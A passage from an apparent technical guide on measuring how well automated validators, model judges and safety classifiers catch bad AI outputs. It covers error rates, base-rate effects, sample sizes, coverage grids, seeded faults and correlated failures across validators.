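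The catch rate of 68.8% therefore depends heavily on how many disguised violations the testers chose to write. If they had written 12 instead of six, with the same success rate on them, it would have been 55%. On ordinary email it could be much higher or lower, as Grynets and colleagues warn. A tester who wants both kinds of information needs two sets, one random and one adversarial, and should report the results separately.

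People who label the sample shouldn't see the validator's verdicts, because they may look harder for faults in flagged outputs and skim accepted ones. They need to label both kinds. A team that reviews only flagged outputs can calculate the precision of the flags but can't tell how many faults the validator missed. A dashboard can't supply the error rates either. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for agents, points out that neither the share of blocked interactions nor the disagreement between an old policy and a new one is an error rate. Both can help a team find cases to investigate, but someone still has to establish which verdicts were right.

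Labelling mistakes distort measurements of a validator most when bad outputs are rare. Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad, and labellers wrongly mark 1% of good outputs as bad. They will produce about ten false "bad" labels for each true one. A perfect validator would accept the ten mislabelled outputs, so it would appear to miss about 91% of the bad outputs. A second, independent reading of every output labelled "bad" removes most of this error and takes little work, because few outputs have that label.

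### Why agreement misleads

Many evaluations report only how often the validator agrees with the human labels, which is its accuracy. This figure can be high even when the validator misses most of the bad outputs. Jain and colleagues had 14 language models validate comments on students' programs. Most accepted over 96% of the good comments, but they typically rejected fewer than 25% of the bad ones. A validator with a catch rate of 25% and a false-alarm rate of 4% would agree with the experts on about 91% of comments, while one that accepted every comment would agree on 92%.

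Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of bad comments (53.5%) but also had the highest false-alarm rate (16.2%). These rates imply agreement of about 81.5%, so ranking validators by agreement would place Gemini below one that never rejects anything.

Cohen's kappa is a common correction. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with $p_e$, the agreement expected if the validator and the labeller gave their verdicts independently, each in their usual proportions:

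$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a validator that accepts everything. The validator with 91% agreement has a kappa of about 0.24, which is a much better indication of how little it improves on accepting everything.

Norman and colleagues calculated both measures for their 21 judges. On MT-Bench, agreement with human raters ranged from 79% to 85%, while kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. For each judge, kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than agreement. Chance can't explain all of this gap, although they attribute it to chance. If a third of verdicts would match by luck, as they assume, 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.78, only 7 or 8 points lower. Ties probably account for much of the rest, because the agreement figure leaves out pairs that the human raters called a tie and the kappa figure apparently includes them. The gap therefore exaggerates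 the effect of chance, but it is still a good reason to distrust a headline agreement figure.

Kappa, however, changes with the base rate. The validator from the worked example, with a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, has a kappa of 0.25 when 1% of outputs are bad and 0.74 when 10% are. Kappas from two test sets with different shares of bad outputs are therefore not comparable.

A validator can also be consistent without being accurate. Norman and colleagues ran most of their judges several times on the same pairs of answers and scored each judge's agreement with itself, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. Qwen 3 8B had the highest score on MT-Bench, 0.992, but it also had the strongest position bias. Reversing the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of the MT-Bench pairs and 37% of the JudgeBench pairs. Its kappa against the correct answers on JudgeBench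 was only 0.29.

A judge with high agreement can also rank two generators in the wrong order. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that a judge with 85% agreement can overstate or understate a generator's success rate by as much as 15 percentage points. The error can differ between generators, so the judge's ranking of two generators is only guaranteed to be right if their true success rates differ by more than 30 points.

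Reporting the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, with the counts behind them, avoids these problems. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* reports both rates and their difference, Youden's J. Unlike kappa, J doesn't depend directly on the base rate, but it gives equal weight to a one-point change in either rate, and those changes are rarely equally valuable.

### Choosing a threshold

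If a stricter threshold raises the example validator's catch rate from 90% to 95% and its false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%, Youden's J stays at 0.85. But among 10,000 outputs of which 1% are bad, the stricter threshold catches five more bad outputs and rejects 495 more good ones. It is worth adopting only if a miss does at least 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. Choosing a threshold therefore requires estimates of the base rate and the harm from each kind of error, or a fixed limit on one of the error rates.

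Some papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a random bad output gets a more suspicious score than a random good one. AUC is useful for comparing scoring methods, but it doesn't measure how a validator performs at the threshold in use. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are justified. That share falls steeply as attacks become rarer, while the AUC stays the same.

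The outputs used to choose a threshold can't also give a fair estimate of its error rates. Suppose a tester scores 100 good outputs and sets the threshold just above the highest score. The measured false-alarm rate is zero, but the next good output has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring higher than all of them. The more options a tester tries, the more luck contributes to the best result. A tester can avoid this bias by choosing on one labelled set and reporting error rates from another.

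This applies to every adjustable part of a validator, including a judge's instructions and the number of votes needed to reject. Jain and colleagues got their best voting results by rejecting a comment when at least four of the 14 validators rejected it. They note that finding this threshold required human labels.

A reserved set also becomes less useful each time someone uses it. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* states that some wording comparisons were made after earlier results were known, and that one follow-up reused a confirmation set. Those comparisons and the follow-up are weaker evidence than a first test on fresh data.

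A random split doesn't always keep the two sets independent. If several outputs are variations on one incident, some will land in each set, and a validator can score well by recognising the incident. Felicia and colleagues avoided this by generating their final test runs from incident descriptions that nobody had used while developing the detection rules.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) calls the two error rates at a fixed threshold the validator's operating point. If a validator's scores are statistically calibrated, 90% of the outputs with a score of 0.9 are bad. A validator can have an acceptable operating point even if its scores are badly calibrated, and the operating point can move after an update to the underlying model.

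### Precision at the real base rate

Test sets usually contain far more bad outputs than ordinary use does, so the precision measured on them is too high. It is better to calculate precision from the false positive and false negative rates measured in the test and the base rate of bad outputs expected in use.

Felicia and colleagues tested their model judge on 108 runs in which an agent went wrong and 108 clean runs of the same tasks. The judge flagged 95.4% of the bad runs and 5.6% of the clean ones, so 94% of its flags were correct. At the 8.1% base rate of bad runs they assumed, 1,000 runs would include 81 bad ones, of which the judge would flag about 77, and 919 clean ones, of which it would flag about 51. About 77 of its 128 flags would then be correct, giving a precision of 60%.

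The 8.1% is the share of bad runs in a larger collection generated with language models, not a rate measured in real use. If one run in 1,000 is bad, the same judge has a precision of about 1.7%, or roughly 59 false alarms for each correct flag.

The 60% precision is itself uncertain. It depends on a false-alarm rate estimated from six false alarms in 108 clean runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.6% to 11.6%. Precision would be 77% at the low end of that interval and 42% at the high end. The clean runs were also unusual because each shared its task with a bad run, while over 90% of the good runs in the larger collection didn't. The judge's false-alarm rate on those other runs could be quite different.

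For this reason, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends measuring the false-alarm rate on the deployed system's harmless traffic and reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates. Which validator is better can also depend on the base rate. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images and finds that at a base rate of 1%, 57% of a single detector's flags would be correct, compared with only 13% of an ensemble's. The ensemble's false-alarm rate was 9.4 times as high, which matters far more when almost no images are fake than when half are.

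### How many outputs a test needs

A validator that misses none of the bad outputs in a test may simply have faced too few. If its true miss rate is $m$, the probability of no misses among $n$ independent bad outputs is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $m$ gives approximately

$$m \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a validator catches all $n$ bad outputs in a test, its miss rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is under 1% takes about 300 bad outputs with no misses. With one miss, it takes about 475, and with two, about 630.

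Finding that many bad outputs is the hard part. The table shows how many a tester needs, and how many random outputs someone would have to label to find them.

| Miss rate to rule out | Bad outputs needed, with no misses | Random outputs at a 1% base rate | Random outputs at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

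At two minutes per output, labelling 300,000 outputs would take 10,000 hours.

The same bound works for any event that never occurred in a test. The gate that Zhang and colleagues examined caught none of 23 defects, so its catch rate is probably below 13%. Good outputs are much easier to collect than defective ones, so tight bounds on the false-alarm rate are more common. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) reports no false alarms in 10,000 cases and, with a slightly more cautious formula, puts the rate below 0.04%. That bound covers only inputs like those in the test. Similarly, according to the paper, testing how well a gate catches attacks in the kind of content it was designed for can't show how it handles other kinds.

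The calculation also requires the outputs to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one attack are closer to a single test than to 300. Even a large sample can't show how a validator handles a type of failure that the sample doesn't contain.

Stratified sampling reduces the number of outputs people need to label. The tester sorts the outputs into groups, or strata, using an easily obtained signal that is associated with bad outputs, such as the topic, the tools an agent used or the score of an unrelated classifier. People then label a larger share of the outputs in strata likely to have more bad ones, and the tester weights each labelled output by the number of outputs it represents.

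Suppose a system has produced a million outputs, 1,000 of them bad, and an easy-to-compute signal puts 800 of the bad ones into a suspicious group of 10,000. Labelling 3,750 outputs from that group should turn up about 300 bad ones. Finding that many by random sampling would take about 300,000 labels. However, labelling only the suspicious group leaves the 200 bad outputs among the other 990,000 almost untested.

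Suppose people also label 10,000 outputs from the remainder and find two bad ones, one of which the validator missed. If it also missed three of the 300 bad outputs found in the suspicious group, a simple count gives four misses in 302, or 1.3%. But each labeled output from the suspicious group stands for about 2.7 outputs, while each from the remainder stands for 99, so the weighted miss rate is about 10.7%. If the validator had caught both bad outputs from the remainder, the weighted estimate would have been 0.8%.

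Stratified sampling can thus give a precise miss rate for the strata where bad outputs are concentrated, but the overall miss rate may still depend on one or two outputs from the other strata. A better sorting signal helps by leaving fewer bad outputs in those other strata. The signal shouldn't be the score of the validator under test, because all its misses score below its threshold and would end up in the strata that people label least.

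### Estimating the true share of bad outputs

Once the error rates are available, a flawed validator can help estimate how many outputs are bad. The share it flags is a mixture of correct flags and false alarms. With $f$ for the share flagged, $b$ for the base rate, $c$ for the catch rate and $a$ for the false-alarm rate,

$$f = bc + (1-b)a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = \frac{f-a}{c-a}$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form. If a validator flags 8% of outputs, catches 90% of bad ones and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the estimated base rate is 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%. At that rate, 10,000 outputs would include 353 bad ones. The validator would flag 318 of them and raise 482 false alarms.

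In this example the raw figure of 8% is more than double the true rate, but the error can go in either direction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its raw score is too high for any generator that is right less than 75% of the time and too low for any that is right more often, so generators look more alike than they are.

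The corrected estimate is only as good as the error rates in it. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for this. Without their adjustments for small samples, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{(c-a)^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + \frac{b^2c(1-c)}{m_B} + \frac{(1-b)^2a(1-a)}{m_G}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs the validator has checked, and $m_B$ and $m_G$ are the numbers of bad and good outputs with human labels. Suppose the 8% comes from 10,000 outputs, and the error rates come from 100 bad and 100 good ones. The 95% interval is then 3.5% plus or minus 4.9 percentage points, which doesn't even exclude zero. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the last term, the false-alarm rate. Labelling 1,000 good outputs instead of 100 narrows the interval to plus or minus 1.7 points.

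When bad outputs are rare, labels on good outputs improve this estimate most, but bounding the miss rate requires labels on bad ones. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, roughly estimating both error rates, and using those estimates to decide how to split the remaining labels between good and bad outputs.

The correction breaks down if the catch rate is close to the false-alarm rate, because the denominator approaches zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the interval can then widen sharply. In the extreme case, Zhang and colleagues' gate flagged nothing, which left no signal to correct. A negative result is a less extreme warning sign. If the validator above flagged only 4% of outputs, the formula would give −1.2%, which could be sampling error but may also mean that the false-alarm rate from the test doesn't apply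 to the current outputs.

Correcting results with a validator's measured error rates assumes that those rates also hold for the unlabelled outputs, and this assumption is often the weakest part of the method. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point. The model was right on 61 of 70 matching pairs and 91 of 94 non-matching pairs, and the study used these rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs. But the labelled pairs all involved AI reviewers, while some of the corrected results compared two human reviewers. The study calls it plausible but untested that the same rates apply there. Comments on the same paper aren't independent, so the study calculated its confidence intervals by resampling whole papers.

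### How many human labels a judge can save

Model judges are attractive because human labels are expensive. A method called prediction-powered inference seems to combine the advantages of both. The judge scores thousands of outputs, people label a few hundred of them, and the difference between the two sets of verdicts on those few hundred is used to correct the judge's average.

Dorner and colleagues prove that the saving has a low ceiling. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. However many outputs the judge scores, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can make human labels worth more than

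$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their number. They then show that $\rho^2$ is at most one half whenever the judge's agreement with the true verdicts is no higher than the generator's own success rate. In that case the factor is at most two, so a judge can replace no more than half of the human labels.

This condition is easy to meet when failures are rare. At a base rate of 3.5%, the validator with a 90% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate gives the correct verdict on 94.8% of outputs, while the generator is right on 96.5%, so the limit applies. The actual factor is about 1.5, so 1,000 human labels are worth about 1,500. At a base rate of 1%, the factor falls to 1.15. High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will save labels. Dorner and colleagues construct cases with agreement arbitrarily close to 100% in which the judge saves none.

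Their experiments largely matched the theory's predictions. On MMLU and MT-Bench, the best possible factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict helped somewhat but didn't raise the factor above two for the strongest generators. Stratified sampling seldom raised it above two either.

A judge can save more labels if checking is much easier than doing the task, or if there is plenty of data to train a specialised validator. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the generator, the limit on the saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. This limit applies only to estimating a generator's success rate, so a validator that saves few labels may still be very useful for blocking bad outputs.

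Reusing labels is one way around the limit. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explains that the Rogan–Gladen correction can use one set of labels for many generators if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. Dorner and colleagues warn that a judge's bias can vary greatly between generators, so without such an assumption each generator needs new labels.

Jain and colleagues offer some evidence that the assumption can work. They estimated their validators' error rates from five generators with human labels, then used those rates to predict how often other generators' comments were good. The predictions were off by at most 1.2 percentage points. But all the generators did the same task with the same prompts, and most had similar success rates. For a less similar generator, a small fresh sample can reveal a large change in the false-alarm rate, but it will rarely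 contain enough bad outputs to reveal a change in the catch rate.

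## Measuring which kinds of failure a validator covers

A validator's catch rate is an average over the failures the test happened to contain. A validator with a high catch rate can still accept every output that has a particular fault, so a tester also needs to know which kinds of failure it covers.

### Three meanings of coverage

"Coverage" can mean the share of outputs that a validator checks, the share of each output's content that it examines, or the share of failure types that it can detect. A validator that checks every output can still examine little of each one and detect few types of failure.

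*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for invented or garbled references in scientific papers. The simplest tool looks up an entry's DOI, a permanent identifier that many publications have. It returned a verdict on every entry but checked almost nothing except the DOI, which only 46% of the genuine entries had. It caught 21.8% of the bad entries.

Another tool, which Kim and colleagues developed alongside their benchmark, reached a verdict on 86% of entries and caught 99.2% of the bad ones among them. In a system that releases undecided entries, its catch rate falls to 82.0%.

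From here on, "coverage" alone means the range of failure types and situations in which a validator can detect a failure.

### How an average hides a blind spot

A validator can have 95% accuracy and still miss every failure of one type. For example, a test set might contain 1,000 good outputs and 1,000 bad ones, with 100 bad outputs for each of ten failure types. A validator that accepts all the good outputs and rejects all the bad ones except those of one type gives 1,900 correct verdicts out of 2,000.

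How much this matters depends on how common the tenth type is in use. If $w_k$ is the share of real failures that are of type $k$, and $c_k$ is the catch rate for that type, the overall catch rate is

$$c = \sum_k w_k c_k$$

The test weighted all ten failure types equally, so the validator's catch rate was 90% even though it missed every failure of the tenth type. If that type accounts for 60% of failures in use, the validator catches only 40% of all failures.

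In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured coverage by fault type in a simulated customer-support desk, where an agent looks up orders and issues refunds. Mohammadi made 50 faulty runs of each type, each by adding one fault to a correct run, and mixed in 100 clean runs. The table shows the catch rates of a set of eight rules and of a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to check every step.

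| Fault | Rules | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches the order again instead of the refund policy | 0% | 100% |
| Fetches the policy for an invented product | 100% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | 100% | 100% |
| Refunds the wrong amount | 100% | 100% |
| Stops before acting or replying | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 0% | 18% |
| All faults | 66.7% | 85.7% |

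The rules can't detect two of the six failure types, and the judge misses most invented promises. The averages still look respectable because neither validator flagged a clean run. The judge's 18% catch rate for invented promises is also an average over unlike cases. Mohammadi used four invented sentences, and the judge caught one of them, an apology with a voucher, all eight times it appeared. It caught the other three only once in 42 runs.

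### Building a failure grid

Chip designers face a similar problem, because a chip has too many possible states to simulate them all. In coverage-driven verification, engineers list the situations they care about and track which ones their tests have reached. They choose points in the design to observe and divide each into bins, which are ranges of values or scenarios (*NOVA*, 2025). They also cross these points, so that one bin can cover a combination such as "the queue is full when a reset arrives". *Coverage closure* means that the tests have reached every bin and, as *Review of Machine Learning for Micro-Electronic Design Verification* (2025) defines it, that the engineers have observed correct behaviour in each.

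A tester can build the same kind of grid for a validator, with failure types as rows and situations as columns. Kim and colleagues based their failure types on invented citations in published papers, then brainstormed others that existing tools might miss. Of the 72 real cases they analysed in detail, 79% fitted a single type cleanly. Sorting real failures this way is a good test of any list of types, since cases that fit badly suggest that a type is missing or poorly defined.

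The choice of rows also determines what counts as a failure. A reference that gives the wrong venue for a real paper is inaccurate, but people disagree about whether it is a hallucination. Kim and colleagues found that changing how such types of error are scored changes which tool ranks first.

The columns should be situations that could affect the validator, such as the language, the length of the text or the tools an agent used. For citation checkers, publication date should be a column, because most of the language models that Kim and colleagues tested wrongly flagged too many papers published after the models' training data ended. Each situation needs good outputs as well as bad ones, or the test will miss false alarms like these.

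Each cell then needs a minimum number of cases. Most types in the two public parts of *HALLMARK* have at least 30 bad entries. If a validator misses none of 30, the bound in the previous section rules out a miss rate above about 10%. Testing fourteen types in five situations, with 30 bad outputs per cell, would take 2,100 bad outputs. Crossing these with a second set of five situations would raise the total to 10,500. Crossing two dimensions at a time and letting the others vary at random is usually more practical.

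The test cases needn't be spread evenly. *Verification, coverage and maximization* (2016), from the verification company Foretellix, compares testing to shooting arrows into a large box to hit hidden stones. If two small corners look suspicious, it suggests shooting perhaps 30% of the arrows into each and the remaining 40% into the rest of the box, which may also contain stones.

The report should give the worst cells beside the average, but some of the worst results will be due to chance. If a validator's true miss rate is 10% in each of 70 cells, and each cell has 30 bad outputs, the worst cell will probably have at least seven misses, or 23%. A tester should therefore run fresh cases in the worst cells before concluding that the validator is weaker there.

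Empty cells belong in the report too. *SIMT-Aware Lockstep Verification and Functional-Coverage Closure Methodology for an Open-Source RISC-V GPGPU* (2026) marks a bin as uncovered if a test could have reached it but none did. It excludes a bin only by citing the line of the design that makes the bin unreachable, and a program checks that no test reached an excluded bin. On its first run, the program found two mistaken exclusions, one of them weeks old. Foretellix has more recently proposed the same practice for AI safety, recording anything nobody checked as a remaining risk.

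A full grid doesn't guarantee a good validator. People write the list of situations by hand and leave things out, which is one reason *Review of Machine Learning for Micro-Electronic Design Verification* warns that coverage closure, or reaching every listed situation, doesn't guarantee a chip without bugs. A test can also reach a situation without checking what happened there. Vedantam (2026), in *Independent Data-Integrity Verification for LLM-Driven Functional Coverage Closure in Hardware Design*, had a language model write tests for three small chip designs until they reached every bin. But Vedantam's test code for one design had been reading data on the wrong clock. A separate monitor that compared the data found the mistake after more than 50 days of development. Each cell in a validator's grid therefore needs both the number of cases run and the number caught.

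### HaloGuard's categories

The safety classifier *HaloGuard 1.0* has one of the most detailed grids, with 2,940 subcategories grouped into 490 categories. The developers cross the subcategories with three features of the request, each with three values: its framing (direct, roleplay or hypothetical), how much detail it asks for, and the format it calls for (prose, a list, or questions and answers). A fully crossed subcategory therefore has 27 cells. The developers count the examples in each cell and can generate more where there are too few.

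The grid also covers false alarms. Seventeen of the 46 parts of its written policy describe ordinary harmless content, such as making up a story or asking about programming. Each harmful subcategory is paired with harmless prompts based on a list of the legitimate uses a classifier is most likely to confuse with it, such as fire investigation for arson.

Translated prompts show why the grid needs both harmful and harmless examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that in early tests, its classifier missed harmful prompts much more often in translation than in English. The developers first added translations of only the harmful prompts to the training data. The classifier then learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence. The developers fixed this by adding translations of harmless prompts too, which now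 cover 46 languages.

This grid organises training data, so a full cell shows what the developers tried to teach the classifier but not whether it learned it. Testing every cell would take far more data than the project's own test set, which has 10,451 prompts, an average of about 21 per category but fewer than four per subcategory. With so few prompts, the test could easily miss a subcategory that the classifier fails to detect.

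### Seeded faults

Real failures are often too rare to fill a grid, so testers plant known faults and count how many the validator catches. Programmers have long tested their test suites this way. In mutation testing, as *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) explains, a tool makes a small change to a working program and runs the tests. If the results differ from the original program's, the tests have "killed" the changed program. The mutation score is the share of changed programs killed.

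To test a validator, the tester adds one fault to a good output and checks whether the validator rejects the result. Because the tester added the fault, they know the right verdict without needing anyone to label the output. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) plants errors in sound reasoning about software vulnerabilities because no labels for reasoning errors exist in that area.

In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language models that compare software diagrams with written descriptions. They defined 11 kinds of defect, made 547 faulty diagrams and tested three models on them, each with two prompts. The models caught 82.4% of the defects overall. They caught 97.8% of attributes that belonged to an unrelated subject, but only 62.3% of missing attributes. Leaving out the two easiest kinds would lower the average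 detection rate across kinds by about 3.6 percentage points, so a tester can raise a validator's score by planting a larger share of obvious faults.

A validator can also catch a high share of planted defects by raising many objections, because one of them is more likely to match the defect by chance. In the same study, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex caught almost equal shares of the planted defects (86.6% and 87.1%). But on unaltered diagrams, human reviewers upheld only 35.5% of GPT-5 mini's objections, compared with 63.7% of GPT-5.3 Codex's.

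Mohammadi's remedy is to run the validator on the clean original of each faulty output and subtract that flag rate from the rate on the faulty outputs. One judge in that experiment was given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six fault types leave the reply unchanged, so for those faults the judge's input was the same as for the clean run. It still flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on the type. Subtracting its flag rate on the clean originals gives zero, which is correct for faults that could not be detected from its input. A smaller model flagged 397 of all 400 runs, so it had a 99% catch rate but could not tell faulty runs from clean ones.

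Documents assumed to be clean may already contain errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted 150 errors, five in each document, and counted every other finding as a false alarm, even if it correctly identified an existing defect. Someone has to read the findings that don't match a planted error before treating them as false alarms.

### Why planted faults can be easier to catch

People can only plant faults they have thought of, and they have often designed the validator with the same faults in mind. Vedantam planted 14 errors to test the checking code, which flagged all of them. Because the errors were chosen by hand, Vedantam claims only that this shows the checks can report a failure.

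Planted faults also tend to be simpler than real ones. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compared bugs written by models with those of real students. The models mostly wrote bugs with a single cause, and 46.4% of their bugs were wrong conditions. The students' mistakes were more varied, and 28.3% fitted none of the named categories. Yet human annotators mistook 83.7% of the model-written programs for students' work and rated their bugs as more plausible than the real ones. A realistic appearance is therefore poor evidence that a set of planted faults resembles real failures.

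Planting a fault can leave extra clues. In 75 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent refunded the wrong amount but its reply stated the correct amount, a contradiction that a judge reading every step could notice. When a real model ran the support desk, its replies always stated the amount it had refunded.

That model also made mistakes of its own. In 60 episodes, the rules and a check of the outcome found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped too early. A judge that had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops (88%) caught only 6 of these 13 (46%). The seven it missed ended with replies that read as if the agent had resolved the case, and none of the planted faults ended that way. Thirteen runs are too few for a precise rate, and the same model acted as both agent and judge, but the drop is large.

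Real failures can also be easier to catch than ones made for a test. Kim and colleagues note that citations invented by a model usually have several defects at once, while those made by altering a genuine entry rarely do. A checker therefore has more chances to catch the model's inventions.

Testers can make planted faults harder to catch by designing them to get past the validator. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) gives a language model a correct program and its tests, and asks for a faulty version that passes them. A larger test suite then confirms that the new version is wrong. As with other adversarial test sets, the share of these faults that a validator catches doesn't measure its everyday catch rate. The best way to check any planted set is to score the validator separately on a small collection of real failures.

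### Checks that examine part of an output

Some validators can examine only certain parts of an output, however many outputs they run on. For example, Elimelech and colleagues built an algebra checker that interrupts a language model when an equation in its working is false, and they measured how often the checker found anything.

The checker ignores prose. It also discards equations that aren't meant to be true for all values, such as definitions and equations to be solved (e.g. $x^2 + 2x + 1 = 0$).

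Elimelech and colleagues found that the checker detected a false equation in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. The table shows the results when the checker could interrupt.

| Model | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks | Answers flagged | Gain among flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | About 22% | 6.0 points |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | About 42% | 6.4 points |
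| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | About 54% | 10.2 points |

Accuracy on unflagged answers hardly changed, so the overall gain is roughly the share of answers flagged multiplied by the accuracy gain on those answers. For Qwen3-30B, the checker flagged 54% of answers and accuracy on them rose 10.2 points, which gives an overall gain of about 5.5 points, close to the measured 5.6. The gain for Qwen3-4B is small largely because the checker found something to correct in only about a fifth of that model's answers.

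A flag here means that an equation failed, but the final answer may still be right. Qwen3-30B got 37.6% of answers wrong without help, but the checker flagged more than half of all its answers, so at least 15% were flagged and correct. In those cases, the model may have recovered from an error, or the equation may have held under an assumption the checker didn't have. If the checker were used to block every flagged answer, it would reject at least a quarter of this model's correct ones.

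An output with no flagged errors may have gone largely unchecked, so anyone using a partial check should record how many claims in each output passed, failed and went unexamined.

### Estimating the failures that nobody found

Planted faults and grids only cover failures that someone thought to look for. The overlap between the failures two validators catch can give a rough estimate of how many real failures both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) includes a task in which AI agents use it to estimate how many distinct documents several sources contain.

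Suppose two validators check the same outputs, and people confirm every flag to remove false alarms. The first validator found 40 bad outputs, the second found 30, and 24 were found by both. The second validator therefore caught 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If it also caught 60% of all the bad outputs, its 30 finds imply a total of 50. In general, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the numbers found and $m$ for the overlap,

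$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50$$

Together the validators found 46 different bad outputs (40 + 30 − 24), so they missed an estimated four. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the actual number missed could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about nine because of chance.

The main assumption is that a bad output caught by one validator is no more likely than any other to be caught by the second. Shared blind spots violate this assumption. If another 20 bad outputs contain a fault that neither validator can detect, the counts of 40, 30 and 24 don't change, so the estimate is still 50 when the true total is 70.

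The estimate can be far too low even without a complete blind spot. Suppose there are 100 bad outputs, of which 50 are easy to catch and 50 are hard. Each of two validators catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and within each group their errors are independent. Each finds 50 on average, with 41 in common, which gives an estimate of 61 bad outputs in total. Together they find 59 different bad outputs, so the estimate implies that they missed two when they missed 41.

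Model judges share such blind spots. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, 26% of the bad comments on students' programs got past all 14 validators, and only 2% were caught by all of them. Any two of those validators would miss that 26%, so even if they erred independently on everything else, the estimate would come to only about 74% of the true total.

Validators that specialise in different failures produce the opposite error. For example, a test suite and a judge of code style may find few of the same bad patches, and this small overlap makes the estimated total too high. For two validators of similar design, the estimate is best treated as a minimum, since the true number of missed failures may be 41 when the estimate is two. How far to trust the estimate depends on how strongly the validators' errors are correlated.

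## Testing whether validators make the same mistakes

Software engineers asked whether separate checks fail together long before language models existed. In N-version programming, an approach from the late 1970s, several people or teams separately write a program from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. If each program fails on one input in 1,000 and they fail independently, any two should fail together on about one input in a million.

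Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that N-version programming was long limited mostly to safety-critical systems because writing a program several times was expensive. Language models have made code much cheaper, and people are experimenting with the method again.

### An experiment with 27 programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of independence. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson first fixed ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment had exposed, and they told the students not to discuss the work with each other. They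 accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random test cases, which were different for each program so that a shared test wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

They then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested "gold" program. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two cases in which eight programs failed.

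Some pairs of programs had failures that overlapped almost completely. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on all 323 of those cases and 613 others. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. A system that went wrong only when both programs failed would have been no more reliable than the Virginia program alone.

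Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which appeared in two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification for these mistakes. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may remove unusual faults more easily than common ones. If the second explanation is right, fixing the most visible mistakes in several validators may leave behind the ones they share.

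The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson conclude only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

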